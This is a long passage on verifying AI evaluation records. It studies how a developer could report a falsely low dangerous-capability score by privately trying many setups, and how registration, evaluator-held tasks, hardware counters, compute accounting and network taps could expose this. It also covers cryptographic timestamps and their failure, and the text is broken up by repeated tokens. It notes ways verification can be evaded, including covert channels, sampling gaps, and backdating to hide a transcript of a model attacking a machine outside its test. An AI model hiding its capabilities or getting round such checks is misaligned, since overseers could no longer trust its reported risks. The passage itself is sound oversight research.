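In a test for dangerous abilities, the developer may prefer a low score. Suppose it tries ten elicitation setups with different prompts, tools and step limits, and the pass rates are normally distributed with a mean of 37% and a standard deviation of four percentage points. The lowest of the ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations, or about six points, below the mean. The developer can therefore expect its lowest score to be about 31%, which is under its 35% limit.

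| Setups tried | Expected lowest pass rate | Chance that at least one is below 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.0% | 31% |
| 3 | 33.6% | 67% |
| 10 | 30.8% | 98% |
| 27 | 29.0% | over 99.9% |

Even the mean would understate the danger, because a criminal with access to the model could also try ten setups and keep the best. The highest of the ten pass rates is expected to be about 43%, which is 12 percentage points above the published rate.

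A rerun would not expose this, because the weakest setup would score about 31% again. With 2,000 attempts, chance moves the pass rate by only about one point, so most of the four-point spread comes from real differences between the setups. To detect the problem, the verifier has to find out about the other nine setups.

### Registering each run before it starts

The developer can commit to reporting a run before it knows the result:

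1. Before the run, it adds an entry to a witnessed log with a salted digest of the manifest, the name of the test and a deadline for reporting. The entry's position in the log is its number.
2. After the run, it adds a second entry that cites this number and commits to the transcripts and the score.
3. If it stops a run early, it gives the reason and commits to the transcripts so far. Otherwise it could watch the first 200 attempts, dislike the pass rate and start again.
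4. The verifier lists every number without an outcome. If the developer can't account for one, the verifier assumes that the result was unfavorable.

A developer that registers ten setups then has to report ten results. This works well against lucky runs, because the developer must register each run before knowing its result. But the verifier still has to trust the developer to register everything. If the only rule is that unregistered results don't count, the developer only needs to register the run it wants to publish, so it could try ten setups in private and then register the weakest.

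Medicine has used this remedy since 2005, when the editors of leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register a clinical trial before the first participant joins. US law is slightly looser. It requires certain drug and device trials to register within 21 days of the first enrollment and to submit a summary of their results within a year of finishing their main data collection, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*.

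Many trials are still missing from the public record. Researchers can estimate how many from the files of ethics committees, which approve trials in advance and keep records that don't depend on the registry. *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials*, a 2025 review, used such files and found that more than ten years after the editors' rule, about a quarter of trials without an industry sponsor were registered late or never, compared with 7.8% of industry trials. *Towards monitoring of global health research* examined 200 completed trials and found that 37% were registered before they started and only 58% had any results reported within four years.

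Registered trials often change as well. A trial's primary outcome is the main thing it sets out to measure, and a researcher who switches it after seeing the data can make a failed trial look successful. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* examined 389 published trials that had clearly registered a primary outcome in advance. A third had changed it, most often by leaving it out or no longer calling it primary. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined 70 articles and found a similar rate of 29% to 37% for primary outcomes, and 50% to 75% for secondary outcomes. These figures include changes that the researchers openly disclosed, so the share of hidden changes is lower. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found major changes in 26.7% of 285 trials in gastroenterology and hepatology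 journals.

Weak enforcement is probably part of the reason. Fines for missing results became possible in the United States only in 2016, according to *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*. Few people check registrations against publications, either. Of 89 articles that measured discrepancies between the two, only one described an attempt to correct them, by sending 58 letters to journals.

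AI developers would find it harder than clinical researchers to switch outcomes, because software can check in seconds whether the published result used the registered scoring rules. But they would find it much easier to hide a run, because the cyber test needs only a few servers for ten hours, while a clinical trial needs hospitals, patients and an ethics committee. Registration would therefore work better if someone other than the developer could count the runs, as ethics committees do for trials.

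### An outside party that counts every use

The evaluator can count the runs if the developer cannot run the test without the evaluator's help. It could keep the 400 tasks and the practice servers on its own machines, so that the model has to connect to them for each attempt. Or it could hand out the tasks but keep the scorer, so that the developer has to submit the model's answers to learn the pass rate. In both cases the evaluator numbers every use and publishes the total next to the score, as in "31%, run 7 of 10", so that readers know to ask about the other nine runs.

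The verifier now has to trust the evaluator to count honestly. Even an honest count is accurate only while the developer has no copy of the tasks. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can save every task during the first official run and rerun the test privately. Keeping the scorer secret helps less than it seems, because a developer can often tell without it whether a break-in succeeded.

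A double-blind test like the one by Trask and colleagues closes this gap, because the developer never sees the tasks and the evaluator has to approve every run. An evaluator could refuse to approve a second run, or approve it only if both results are made public.

Even so, the developer could write 400 similar tasks of its own, find the setup that performs worst on them and bring only that one to the official test. The evaluator should therefore choose some of the setups itself.

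Outsiders also can't use a count of runs that stays private. Arena held the votes and knew how many variants each company had submitted, but its policy was to publish results only for publicly available models, so outsiders had to reconstruct the counts from scraped data. Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and set a public limit on private tests, for example three variants per company at a time.

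### Counters in the hardware

An enclave on a chip could count the tests instead, adding one to a counter whenever it starts a test and including the number in its signed report. If the developer presents report 7, the verifier can ask for reports 1 to 6 and a fresh report that shows the current count. The counter has to survive restarts, or the developer could reset it by switching off the power.

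As with any attestation, the verifier trusts the manufacturer and the chip's defenses against tampering. The bigger problem is that the counter covers only one chip, so the developer can run the test on another. The evaluator could prevent this by encrypting the tasks so that only enclaves with counters can read them. If the tasks were not secret, every chip that could run the model would need a counter.

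The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* proposes monitoring hardware that could cover all AI chips. FlexHEG stands for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, and the sealed enclosure that Petrie, Aarne and colleagues designed belongs to the same line of work. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the secure processor beside the AI chip might count the chip's operations, save snapshots of its memory and compare them with the declared work. The count would show how much computation the chip had done, but not whether it had been testing a model or answering customers. The snapshots could show this, but they contain the weights and the code, so the developer would have to trust the monitoring hardware with its most valuable secrets.

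### Accounting for every chip-hour

Compute accounting approaches the problem from the other end. The developer lists everything its chips did, the verifier checks the list, and the two of them work out how much computing time is left over:

unexplained time = total chip-hours − verified chip-hours

If the remaining compute is too small for a forbidden activity, that activity did not take place on those chips. To check the list of declared work, the verifier can rerun random parts of it in a data center that both sides trust. This method adds evidence about undeclared work, which neither a log nor a rerun of the official test can provide. The verifier must know about every chip, so a secret or rented data center would defeat the method.

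The idea comes from proposals to limit the training of very large models, which occupies a large share of a company's chips for weeks. A hidden evaluation uses far less compute. Suppose the developer has 10,000 chips, or 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the cyber test runs on eight chips for ten hours. One hidden test would then use 80 chip-hours, about one part in 90,000 of the month's total. To rule out even ten such tests, the developer would have to account for about 99.99% of that total.

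Real compute accounts are much rougher. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A run the developer declares as 10²⁵ operations might take 1.5 × 10²⁵, so a third of the work would be missing from the accounts.

Accounting for every copy of the model is more promising than accounting for every chip. If security measures keep an unreleased model's weights on 64 chips, those chips provide 46,080 chip-hours in a month, and one hidden test uses one part in 576 of that total. The verifier might be able to detect a test of that size, especially with access to the chips' logs. The developer may already want such measures to prevent theft, but the verifier would need proof that no copy of the weights had left those chips.

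### Recording everything that crosses the wire

A more ambitious design takes the choice of what to record away from the developer. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes recording all the network traffic of AI servers. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and wrote the paper with a treaty between rival states in mind. Applied to a developer and a verifier, the system would work like this:

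1. The developer groups its servers into sealed units, each with perhaps a few hundred AI chips. Data can enter and leave a unit only through monitored links.
2. A network tap, a simple device with no software, copies the traffic on each link and hashes it in small batches. It does not interpret the contents.
3. The tap signs the hashes and sends them to the verifier. An optical splitter gives the developer the same signal, so that it can confirm that nothing except hashes is leaving.
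4. The developer keeps the traffic itself, or a way of reproducing it exactly, with a manifest that says what each stretch of hashes contains.
5. Months or years later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The developer must feed the matching data into an isolated audit room inside its own building.
6. At least three small computer clusters repeat the work there and compare their answers. The developer trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the last. Only a brief verdict leaves the room.

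If the data is missing or doesn't match its hash, the developer fails the challenge. The tap hashes the traffic before anyone knows the result, so the developer can't leave out a run after seeing that it went badly. The verifier can also examine old traffic with new software, so a developer who cheats has to anticipate detection methods that don't exist yet.

The design depends more on physical security than on trusted chips. Cankaya assumes that guards, cameras or sensors watch who enters the building and which devices they touch, and that inspectors check the cabling and optical parts. The developer must record details such as the batch size and software version so that its calculations can be reproduced exactly in the audit room. Cankaya also assumes that a cheater wants to stay hidden, and so fails for good once anybody notices, whereas an open attacker could try again after each failure.

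These assumptions hold less well for small evaluations. Cankaya considers it much more achievable to keep hidden signals, such as those sent by radio or over power lines, below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. That limit may be enough to stop a company from secretly running a large service. But a pass rate is only a few bytes long, so a hidden test inside the unit could send out its result even over a very slow channel.

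Random sampling can also miss hidden runs. In one of Cankaya's examples, a fleet of 200,000 chips answers 17 billion requests a day. Another 1,000 chips running zero-knowledge proofs, which might one day replace the audit room, would check about 108,000 of those requests. A hidden cyber test with 2,000 attempts of 50 steps each would add 100,000 requests, and the sample would include at least one of them about 47% of the time. With only 100 chips running proofs, the chance falls to about 6%.

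Even if the sample includes the hidden test, the request will rerun correctly, because it was a real request to a real model. So somebody has to notice that a request labeled as customer traffic is actually a test task. Cankaya suggests using AI inspectors for this, but acknowledges that text in the files could manipulate them. The verifier would do better to concentrate on traffic to the unreleased model, where there are no ordinary customer requests to hide a test among.

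Cankaya expects that governments and companies will accept such a system only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Installation should take weeks or months, using parts that already exist. These targets are untested because nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya describes the paper as a working draft and invites experts to point out errors. Its open questions include what traffic enters and leaves an AI data center, and how to tell cheating from a faulty chip when a hash fails to match. *If you can't trust then verify*, a simplified account that Cankaya reviewed, also stresses that many pieces need extensive work.

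A reader of the copy on the LessWrong forum of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* argued that roughly classifying what chips are doing should come first, as an early warning. This may be sensible for detecting secret training, but it would help little with evaluations, which look much like ordinary use of the model.

### What employees know

People can report runs that no device recorded. An auditor could ask each engineer separately which tests they ran on the model and with which setups, then compare the answers with the numbered entries in the log. The developer could also require the people who ran the tests to sign a statement that the log is complete. Whistleblower programs protect employees who come forward on their own.

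A witnessed log strengthens such testimony. If an engineer hands over a transcript from an unregistered run, the verifier can check it against the committed weights to rule out fabrication, then look for the run in the log. If the developer has promised to log every run, the missing entry is evidence that the developer broke that promise, and the developer can't backdate an entry to hide it.

This method depends on employees knowing about the hidden runs and being willing to talk. A small, loyal team might keep a secret for years, and a developer that automates its testing may need only one person to start ten runs. Employees also have careers and shares to protect. But testimony is the only remedy here that covers private rehearsals on tasks the developer wrote itself as easily as it covers official runs.

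### How soon these methods could work

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the technical feasibility of most of these remedies, or close variants of them, and estimates how long they would take to design and put in place.

| Mechanism | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported evaluations | High | Under 1 year |
| Registry of training runs on each chip | High | Under 1 year |
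| Whistleblower programs | High | Under 1 year |
| Interviews with staff | High | Under 1 year |
| Compute accounting | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Rerunning parts of the declared work | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Monitoring by FlexHEG hardware | Medium | 2–5 years |

"High" means that the catalogue's authors know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means that the mechanism needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. The authors assume political will comparable to the US response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, and have low confidence in most of their estimates. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) similarly predicts that, given serious effort, verification in data centers will be possible within a few years, using special hardware and a shared data center for confidential checks.

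The ratings measure how easy a mechanism is to build, not how much it would prove, which is why self-reported evaluations share the top rating. They are also based on the assumption that the cheater is a government with billions of dollars to spend. A verifier checking a single company has an easier task in that respect, but has to find something much smaller than a large training run.

For the cyber test, the developer and an outside evaluator could start with the methods that need no new hardware. The developer would register every run. The evaluator would keep the tasks, choose some of the setups and publish the number of uses. An auditor would interview the staff. The developer could still rehearse in private, but it would have to keep its engineers quiet, and it could no longer choose freely among ten official results.

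## How long the proof lasts

A court may ask for the record of the cyber test after three years, but a long lawsuit or a treaty dispute could require it after twenty. By then, some of today's cryptography will probably have failed. Signatures are likely to fail before hash functions, so the developer needs to know which parts of its proof depend on signatures.

### What depends on a signature

Salted digests, hash chains and Merkle trees need only a sound hash function. A root in an old newspaper or Bitcoin block also needs surviving copies of the newspaper or blockchain. Signed manifests, RFC 3161 tokens, tree heads and attestations need a sound hash function and a signature that only the signer can produce.

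A signature scheme fails when someone can work out the private key from the public key. A timestamp authority can't prevent this by destroying its private key, because the public key remains in every copy of its certificate.

Suppose the developer can recover a timestamping authority's signing key in 2029, shortly after an accident. The developer could then remove the transcript in which the model attacked a machine outside the test, rebuild the tree, and forge a token that gives the new root the date of the original test and passes every check. An honest developer could no longer rely on its real token as proof either, because nobody could tell it from a forged one.

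| Part of the proof | What a forger can do once the signature scheme fails |
|---|---|
| Salted digest, hash chain or Merkle tree | Nothing new |
| Root in a newspaper or in Bitcoin | Nothing new |
| Signed manifest | Sign a false manifest in the developer's name |
| RFC 3161 token | Give a new file an old date |
| Countersigned tree head | Invent a different history for a log |
| Attestation | Claim that an enclave ran a test that never took place |

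If the developer had also anchored the original root in Bitcoin, it could not produce a matching block for the forged root. But the verifier has to know to expect a block, so the developer should announce publicly that it anchors every root. If the promise appeared only in the manifest, the developer could leave it out of a forged one.

Witnesses can also limit the damage. If a witness switches to a new key in time and keeps the latest tree head it signed, it will still reject a log that contradicts that tree head.

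Pedersen commitments stop binding the developer once it can compute discrete logarithms, even though they contain no signature. If the developer opened the commitment to the total of 620 passes and had the opening timestamped before then, that opening remains good evidence.

### The announcements of December 2026

On December 2, 2026, the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and two other US government bodies said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries "that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". They added that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that, on the same day, the NSA separately urged operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to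 resist quantum computers as well as ordinary ones.

On December 3, Google wrote that its Chrome browser "intends to stop trusting Certification Authority (CA) keys using ECDSA P-256", starting March 15, 2027. P-256 is an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure that links a private key to its public key. According to *Where else does P-256 live?* (Hurst, 2026), authorities with such keys issued about a quarter of the web's current certificates. More than 99% of those will expire before the deadline.

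On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses "are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed". The companies wrote that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public" and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

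The agencies and companies have not disclosed which algorithms have these weaknesses, what an attack would cost, or exactly when the researchers found them. Google did not explain why it chose P-256. Martin reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a source about a weakness in P-256, but Schneier did not know the details and Martin's news organization could not confirm the account. Google may simply be following the NSA, whose approved list has excluded P-256 since 2015, according to the cryptographer Adam Back.

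*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA (an older signature and encryption scheme) or elliptic curves. Hurst suspects that the attack is expensive, because Chrome is rejecting only the authorities' keys, each of which can vouch for any website, and not the keys of individual sites.

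If Hurst is right, a timestamp authority should worry more than a developer that signs its own manifests. An attacker who stole one authority key could backdate files for every customer, so the key could be worth an expensive attack.

### Which signatures use P-256

The signing systems that an evaluation record might rely on use several different algorithms:

| Signed item | Usual algorithm |
|---|---|
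| RFC 3161 token | The authority's choice, often RSA |
| Certificate Transparency tree head | P-256 |
| Rekor tree head, version 1 | P-256 |
| Rekor tree head, version 2 | Ed25519, which uses a different curve of about the same size |
| Attestation from an Intel enclave | P-256 |
| Attestation from an AMD or NVIDIA chip | P-384, a larger curve |
| Pulse from NIST's randomness beacon | RSA |

Hurst points out that outsiders do not know whether the weakness extends to other curves of the same size, so switching from P-256 to Ed25519 may not help. In its advisory, the NSA accepts P-384 in the meantime. Bitcoin users sign their payments with another curve of this size, but an OpenTimestamps proof relies on the blockchain's hashes, not those signatures.

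The developer can switch timestamp authorities within a day. Replacing the signing algorithm in chips already in a data center may take much longer, so attestations from those chips especially need a second, independent date.

### How strong the hash functions are

A large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve signatures completely, using an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. It would weaken hash functions much less, since finding a preimage of a 256-bit digest would still take about 2¹²⁸ steps.

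On ordinary computers, the published attacks on SHA-256 work only on shortened versions. The full function scrambles each block of data in 64 steps, and in 2024 cryptographers produced a collision for a 31-step version. Each additional step makes the attack much harder, so this is much less than halfway to breaking the full function. SHA-3, a newer NIST standard with a different design, has 24 rounds. By 2022, the best collision attacks on that family worked on versions with up to six rounds, and the six-round attack was barely faster than trial and error.

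AI could speed up this work. In July 2026, Anthropic published two new attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found at a cost of about $100,000 each. One was on HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard. It reduced the expected number of operations needed to break the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. The other sped up an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher, by a factor of 200 to 800. That attack is still impractical, because it works on only 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds and requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice.

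Anthropic also reported gains of less than a factor of ten against SHA-1 and Poseidon, a hash function common in zero-knowledge proofs. It reported no results on SHA-256 or SHA-3.

These two kinds of progress would affect an evaluation record very differently. If finding a SHA-256 collision took 800 times less computation, the Bitcoin network would need about 14 million years to find one, instead of 11 billion. If an attack halved the exponent, from 2¹²⁸ to 2⁶⁴, the network would need about 0.02 seconds. The HAWK attack came close to halving the exponent by exploiting a hidden symmetry in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. SHA-256 isn't built on such a regular mathematical structure, so gradual progress like that on AES seems more likely.

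CryptanalysisBench is a set of 191 code-breaking tasks that researchers from Anthropic and several universities released on July 20, 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026). The tasks cover six families of algorithms, including hash functions, and come mainly from four NIST competitions. Schneier (2026) reports in *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* that five leading models broke 65% to 86% of the schemes that people already knew how to break. Each model also broke between six and twelve full-strength schemes that had no known practical attack. The published summary doesn't give the number of hash functions among these, and it mentions no break of an algorithm from the hardest group, which consists of those in everyday use.

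These results are five months old, and the December findings came from unreleased models. Some indirect evidence suggests that those findings do not involve SHA-256. One of NIST's post-quantum standards, SLH-DSA, builds signatures entirely from hash functions, including SHA-256, and NIST (2026) wrote on December 3 that it "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards". However, SLH-DSA relies mainly on preimage and second-preimage resistance, whereas an evaluation record also needs collision resistance, so that the developer cannot prepare two records with the same hash.

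Even a practical collision attack on SHA-256 would not invalidate old records. If the first collision is found in 2035, a developer that published a digest in 2026 could not have prepared two versions of the file with that digest. To replace the file later, the developer would need a second preimage, a different file with the same digest, which nobody can find in practice even for MD5.

This reasoning fails if the developer had a secret attack in 2026. That is less far-fetched than it was, because two AI developers now know of unpublished weaknesses in widely used cryptography. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and have restricted access to them, and there is no evidence that either developer could forge a SHA-256 digest. But a verifier would prefer not to rely on a developer's word that it can't.

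As a precaution, the manifest can list two digests of every file, one from SHA-256 and one from SHA3-256. A dishonest developer would then need two files that collide under both functions. The extra digest adds only 32 bytes per file and a second hashing pass.

### Renewing the proof

The developer can keep a proof valid by having it timestamped again before its algorithms fail. For example, a token from 2026 with a P-256 signature would need a new timestamp before anyone could forge P-256 signatures. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta described this idea in 1992, and RFC 4998, an internet standard from 2007, defines a file format for it.

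1. In early 2027, the developer hashes the old token and sends the digest to an authority that signs with a post-quantum algorithm.
2. It stores the new token with the old one, together with the certificates that a verifier will need to check both.
3. In 2046, the verifier checks the new token, which proves that the old one existed in early 2027.
4. If nobody could forge P-256 signatures in early 2027, the old token must be genuine, so the record existed in 2026.

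The developer adds a third token before the second one's algorithm weakens, and so on. Renewal doesn't require access to the transcripts or the weights. One Merkle tree can cover thousands of old tokens, so a single request can renew a whole archive.

Step 4 is the difficult one, because a token renewed too late proves only that the old token existed at a time when someone could already have forged it. Since Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, a verifier can't be sure how early a renewal had to happen. The developer therefore shouldn't wait for a post-quantum authority, since it can put the root of all its existing tokens into Bitcoin today and add the post-quantum token later.

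Official deadlines are little help in deciding when to renew. Robinson (2026), in *Post-quantum deadlines scatter from 2027 to 2035*, explains that each covers a different kind of system. Chrome's deadline applies only to websites. A presidential order sets a deadline at the end of 2031 for signatures in important federal systems, and NIST's guidance rules out public-key algorithms vulnerable to quantum computers after 2035. NIST has promised a faster timetable, but a private archive of evaluation records will still have to set its own.

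If the hash function is the weak part, stamping the old token again is not enough. The token contains only the SHA-256 digest of the manifest, so it would fit any other file with the same digest. While SHA-256 is still sound, the developer has to hash the original files again with a new function H′ and get a timestamp on

H′(H′(file), H′(all earlier evidence))

The verifier later checks that the same file matches both the old digest and the new one. The developer must compute a new digest for every file in the manifest, because the manifest identifies the weights and transcripts only by their SHA-256 digests. At the speeds Sigstore measured, hashing a terabyte of weights takes between a few minutes and a few hours, which is little work for a task done every decade or two.

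Only someone with the files can renew their digests. An auditor who received a digest in place of the exploit code can't renew that digest, and a witness that stores only tree heads can't renew anything below them. If the developer has already deleted a transcript, its old digest will stop being reliable evidence once SHA-256 is no longer secure.

### Sound algorithms in faulty software

A proof can also fail because of a programming error, even if its algorithms are sound. *No, not RSA-2048*, by the software security company Chainguard, describes such an error in Sigstore, which developers can use to sign models and manifests. Chainguard found the error with the help of AI and reported it on November 22, 2026. Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day, and Chainguard published the details on December 3.

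Sigstore normally issues a certificate that lasts about ten minutes and links a new public key to the signer's online identity. The signer uses the private key once and then deletes it. Years later, a verifier can use an RFC 3161 token or a Rekor entry to confirm that the signature was made during those ten minutes.

The error involved Ed25519 signatures. A signature consists of a point R on the curve and a number S. To check it against a message m and a public key A, the software tests whether

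S × B = R + H(R, A, m) × A

where B is a fixed public point. Sigstore accepted a public key A that behaves like zero. Multiplying it by any number gives zero again, so the term containing the message vanishes, leaving S × B = R. A signature with S = 0 and R equal to that same zero point is then valid for every possible message.

An attacker who had stolen one login token could get a certificate for this key and have the 64-byte signature timestamped within ten minutes. The same signature and timestamp would then be valid for any file the attacker wrote later, so a manifest written in 2029 could appear to have a valid signature from 2026. Chainguard says neither the handling of the unusual key nor the design of the timestamps was broken on its own, which is why tools that examine one program at a time missed the problem.

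A developer is better protected if it has both the manifest and the signature timestamped. The attacker could reuse the signature for a new manifest, but the token would contain the old manifest's digest.

An even simpler mistake came to light in October 2026. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, recovered several private keys of the certificate authority eMudhra, including the numbers 4, 56 and 115. A private key should be so large that nobody can find it by trying numbers in order. The attack needed no weakness in the mathematics, and a larger curve would not have helped if the software still chose tiny numbers. Tokens from two authorities that use different software protect against both of these mistakes better than two tokens from the same supplier.

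### Keeping the files, salts and keys

Renewal keeps a digest convincing, but the verifier also needs the file. Suppose each copy of a record has a 2% chance of being lost in any year, and the developer keeps three copies in different places. If it never checks the copies, each has an 18% chance of being lost within ten years, and the chance of losing all three is about 0.6%. If it checks every year and replaces any missing copy, the chance of losing all three falls below 0.01%.

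This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. Three copies under one company's control can all disappear in the same bankruptcy, cyberattack or routine deletion of old data. A developer that regrets a result may also want the copies gone. An outside archive should therefore keep at least one copy that the developer cannot have deleted.

The developer will want to encrypt that copy, but renewal can't guarantee that it stays secret. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. If the developer uses an elliptic curve to protect the encryption key, a thief who copies the archive today may be able to read the weights in ten years. Encrypting the archive again in 2030 wouldn't protect the stolen copy. The developer should use post-quantum encryption from the start, or hand over the key in person.

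Salts are small but easy to misplace, particularly if each of the 2,000 transcripts has its own. The developer can compute them all from a single secret key K:

rⱼ = MAC(K, j)

It then has to preserve only 32 bytes. Opening transcript 4 reveals r₄ but gives no practical way to find K or the other salts.

However, losing K would now make every commitment in the test impossible to open, and anyone who obtained it could guess the short transcripts from their digests. The developer can reduce both risks by splitting K among five parties so that any three can recover it. It picks two random numbers a and b, and gives party i the value

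f(i) = K + a × i + b × i² mod p

where p is a prime larger than K. Any three of these values determine K, while two reveal nothing about it. The developer could give the shares to an auditor, a law firm, a university, a regulator and an insurer. Two of them could lose their shares without harm, and two dishonest ones could not open anything.

The record must also remain usable. In twenty years, the container images may not run on any available computer, and the chips that the inference software needs may be obsolete. Besides the original files, the developer should keep the software that computed the digests and a written description of how it joined salts, numbers and messages.

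If all copies of the transcripts are lost, a verifier can't check any of the 620 passes, even if the 2026 root has been renewed correctly.

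## What developers and laws do now

No frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable models) or government AI institute appears to publish digests of the weights it tested, its harness or its transcripts. This is hard to prove, and some developers may keep private digests, which don't help a verifier. A developer could start hashing and timestamping its evaluation records this week, because the software is free and hashing even a terabyte of weights takes at most a few hours.

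Developers report their tests in system cards, long documents that accompany a new model, and sometimes revise the cards later. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, begins with a list of changes, including a correction to the findings of an outside group, Eleos AI Research. Readers who saved the first version can compare it with the revised one, but they can't check whether anyone has changed the underlying test transcripts.

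Websites that host downloadable models usually show a digest of every large file, and NVIDIA signs the models in its catalog. These digests identify the model a company released, which may not be the one it tested. UK AISI's Inspect can record the Git commit of the evaluation code, a hash that identifies the exact version, but this entry is as easy to edit as the rest of the log.

### Fifteen hashes of secret software flaws

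The nearest thing to a public commitment from a frontier developer concerns software flaws that its model found. When Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7, 2026, it said that the model had discovered thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. More than 99% of them were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Instead, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, published the hashes of 15 documents, each of which describes a flaw or contains a program that exploits one. This is the hash for a flaw in software that runs virtual machines:

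```
b63304b28375c023abaa305e68f19f3f8ee14516dd463a72a2e30853
```

Six of the other documents cover ways for an ordinary user to take full control of a computer, three cover cryptography libraries, and two cover attacks on web browsers. The remaining three cover a way past a phone's lock screen, an attack that remotely crashes an operating system, and a logic error in Linux.

The hash function is SHA3-224, which produces 224-bit digests. Carlini and colleagues write that its preimage resistance keeps the documents secret, and that "for similar reasons" they can't reveal a different document later. The second claim depends instead on collision resistance, because Anthropic wrote the documents itself and could have looked for two with the same hash. SHA3-224 is also collision resistant, and the Bitcoin network would need more than 100,000 years to find a collision by trial and error.

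The hashes prove that Anthropic had 15 particular files when it published the post. Carlini and colleagues concede in a footnote that the hashes prove nothing about the files' contents, and that the files could be empty. None of them is empty, because every empty file has the same well-known digest and it isn't on the list, but they could be gibberish. Proof of the date depends on copies that other people saved, because Anthropic controls the page and edited it two days later to update the author list. A timestamp from an outside service would be better evidence of the date.

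Anthropic promised to replace each hash with the document itself within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software. On July 17, 101 days after the post, it had not yet replaced any of the 15 hashes. Anthropic was not necessarily late, because the post doesn't say when the flaws were reported, and the document for a flaw reported on the day of the post would not be due until August 20. But one of the flaws had become public on the morning of the post, so secrecy was no longer much of a reason to withhold its document.

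Once Anthropic reveals the document behind a hash, a reader can check that the two match, then install the old version of the software and see whether the attack works. Software flaws are unusually well suited to commitments because readers can confirm them without relying on the AI developer's account of how they were found. Readers can't test a transcript of a failed attempt this way.

The 15 hashes therefore can't support claims about how often the model succeeds. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos produced working attacks on the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine 181 times, while an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced only two in several hundred attempts. They also report that the run that found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system cost less than $50, but was one of a thousand runs that together cost almost $20,000. A verifier would also need the transcripts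 of the failures to check these figures, and none of the hashes covers those.

### A public ledger and its dates

On May 22, Anthropic added a separate ledger with a hash for each finding that it has reported or plans to report. The ledger had 7,349 entries by November 2 (Anthropic, 2026). Before Anthropic notifies a project's maintainers, an entry shows only a hash and a date. The severity is added after the maintainers are notified, and the project's name and the type of flaw are added when the confidentiality period ends.

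Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) tells readers to check an opened entry by downloading its file and comparing the file's SHA3-512 digest with the one in the ledger. Each finding is a JSON file in a canonical encoding, containing the description, the steps to reproduce the flaw, the severity ratings at the time, and the SHA-256 digest of the program that demonstrates the flaw. If an outside security firm later changes its severity rating, the page shows the new rating beside the original, so Anthropic can't quietly revise the original.

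This file differs from the documents that Anthropic hashed in April, so opening a ledger entry does not open an April hash. For example, the dashboard now describes a flaw in Firecracker, a program for running virtual machines. This may well be the flaw behind the hash above, but a reader can't confirm that without the original document.

The ledger's dates are weak evidence. Anthropic says the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than when it computed or first listed the hash. An outsider can therefore be sure only that an entry existed when someone first saved a copy of the page. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, also found that Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice in its first few months, both times in bulk, and that the stated dates for revealing findings did not match when they appeared. Each version of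 the dashboard includes a hash of its data, which helps readers who keep old versions, but the dashboard mentions no outside timestamps or witnesses.

Garrity, whose employer sells data on software flaws, counted 202 fixed findings in the ledger and 245 withdrawn ones. Many withdrawals may be harmless, since Anthropic withdraws and replaces an entry when it edits the details. But if it withdraws an entry before revealing its contents, outsiders see only the hash and the date. If an evaluation log had the same rule, a developer could withdraw runs it disliked without revealing their results. Anthropic promises never to remove a hash, so readers can at least count the withdrawals.

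A ledger also needs deadlines that outsiders can enforce. In June, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) identified ten findings that were still unopened after the company's 90-day limit. These may not have broken the policy, which allows extensions and a 45-day wait after a patch, but an outsider could hardly tell. A developer committing to test results should choose a simpler rule.

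### Audrey Tang's proposal

In August 2026, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposed applying commitments to the tests themselves. Tang had helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center in 2023, and SpaceXAI had recently asked for Tang's help in releasing its "For You" recommendation engine. Releasing only the weights could help fraudsters without establishing which system the company had released.

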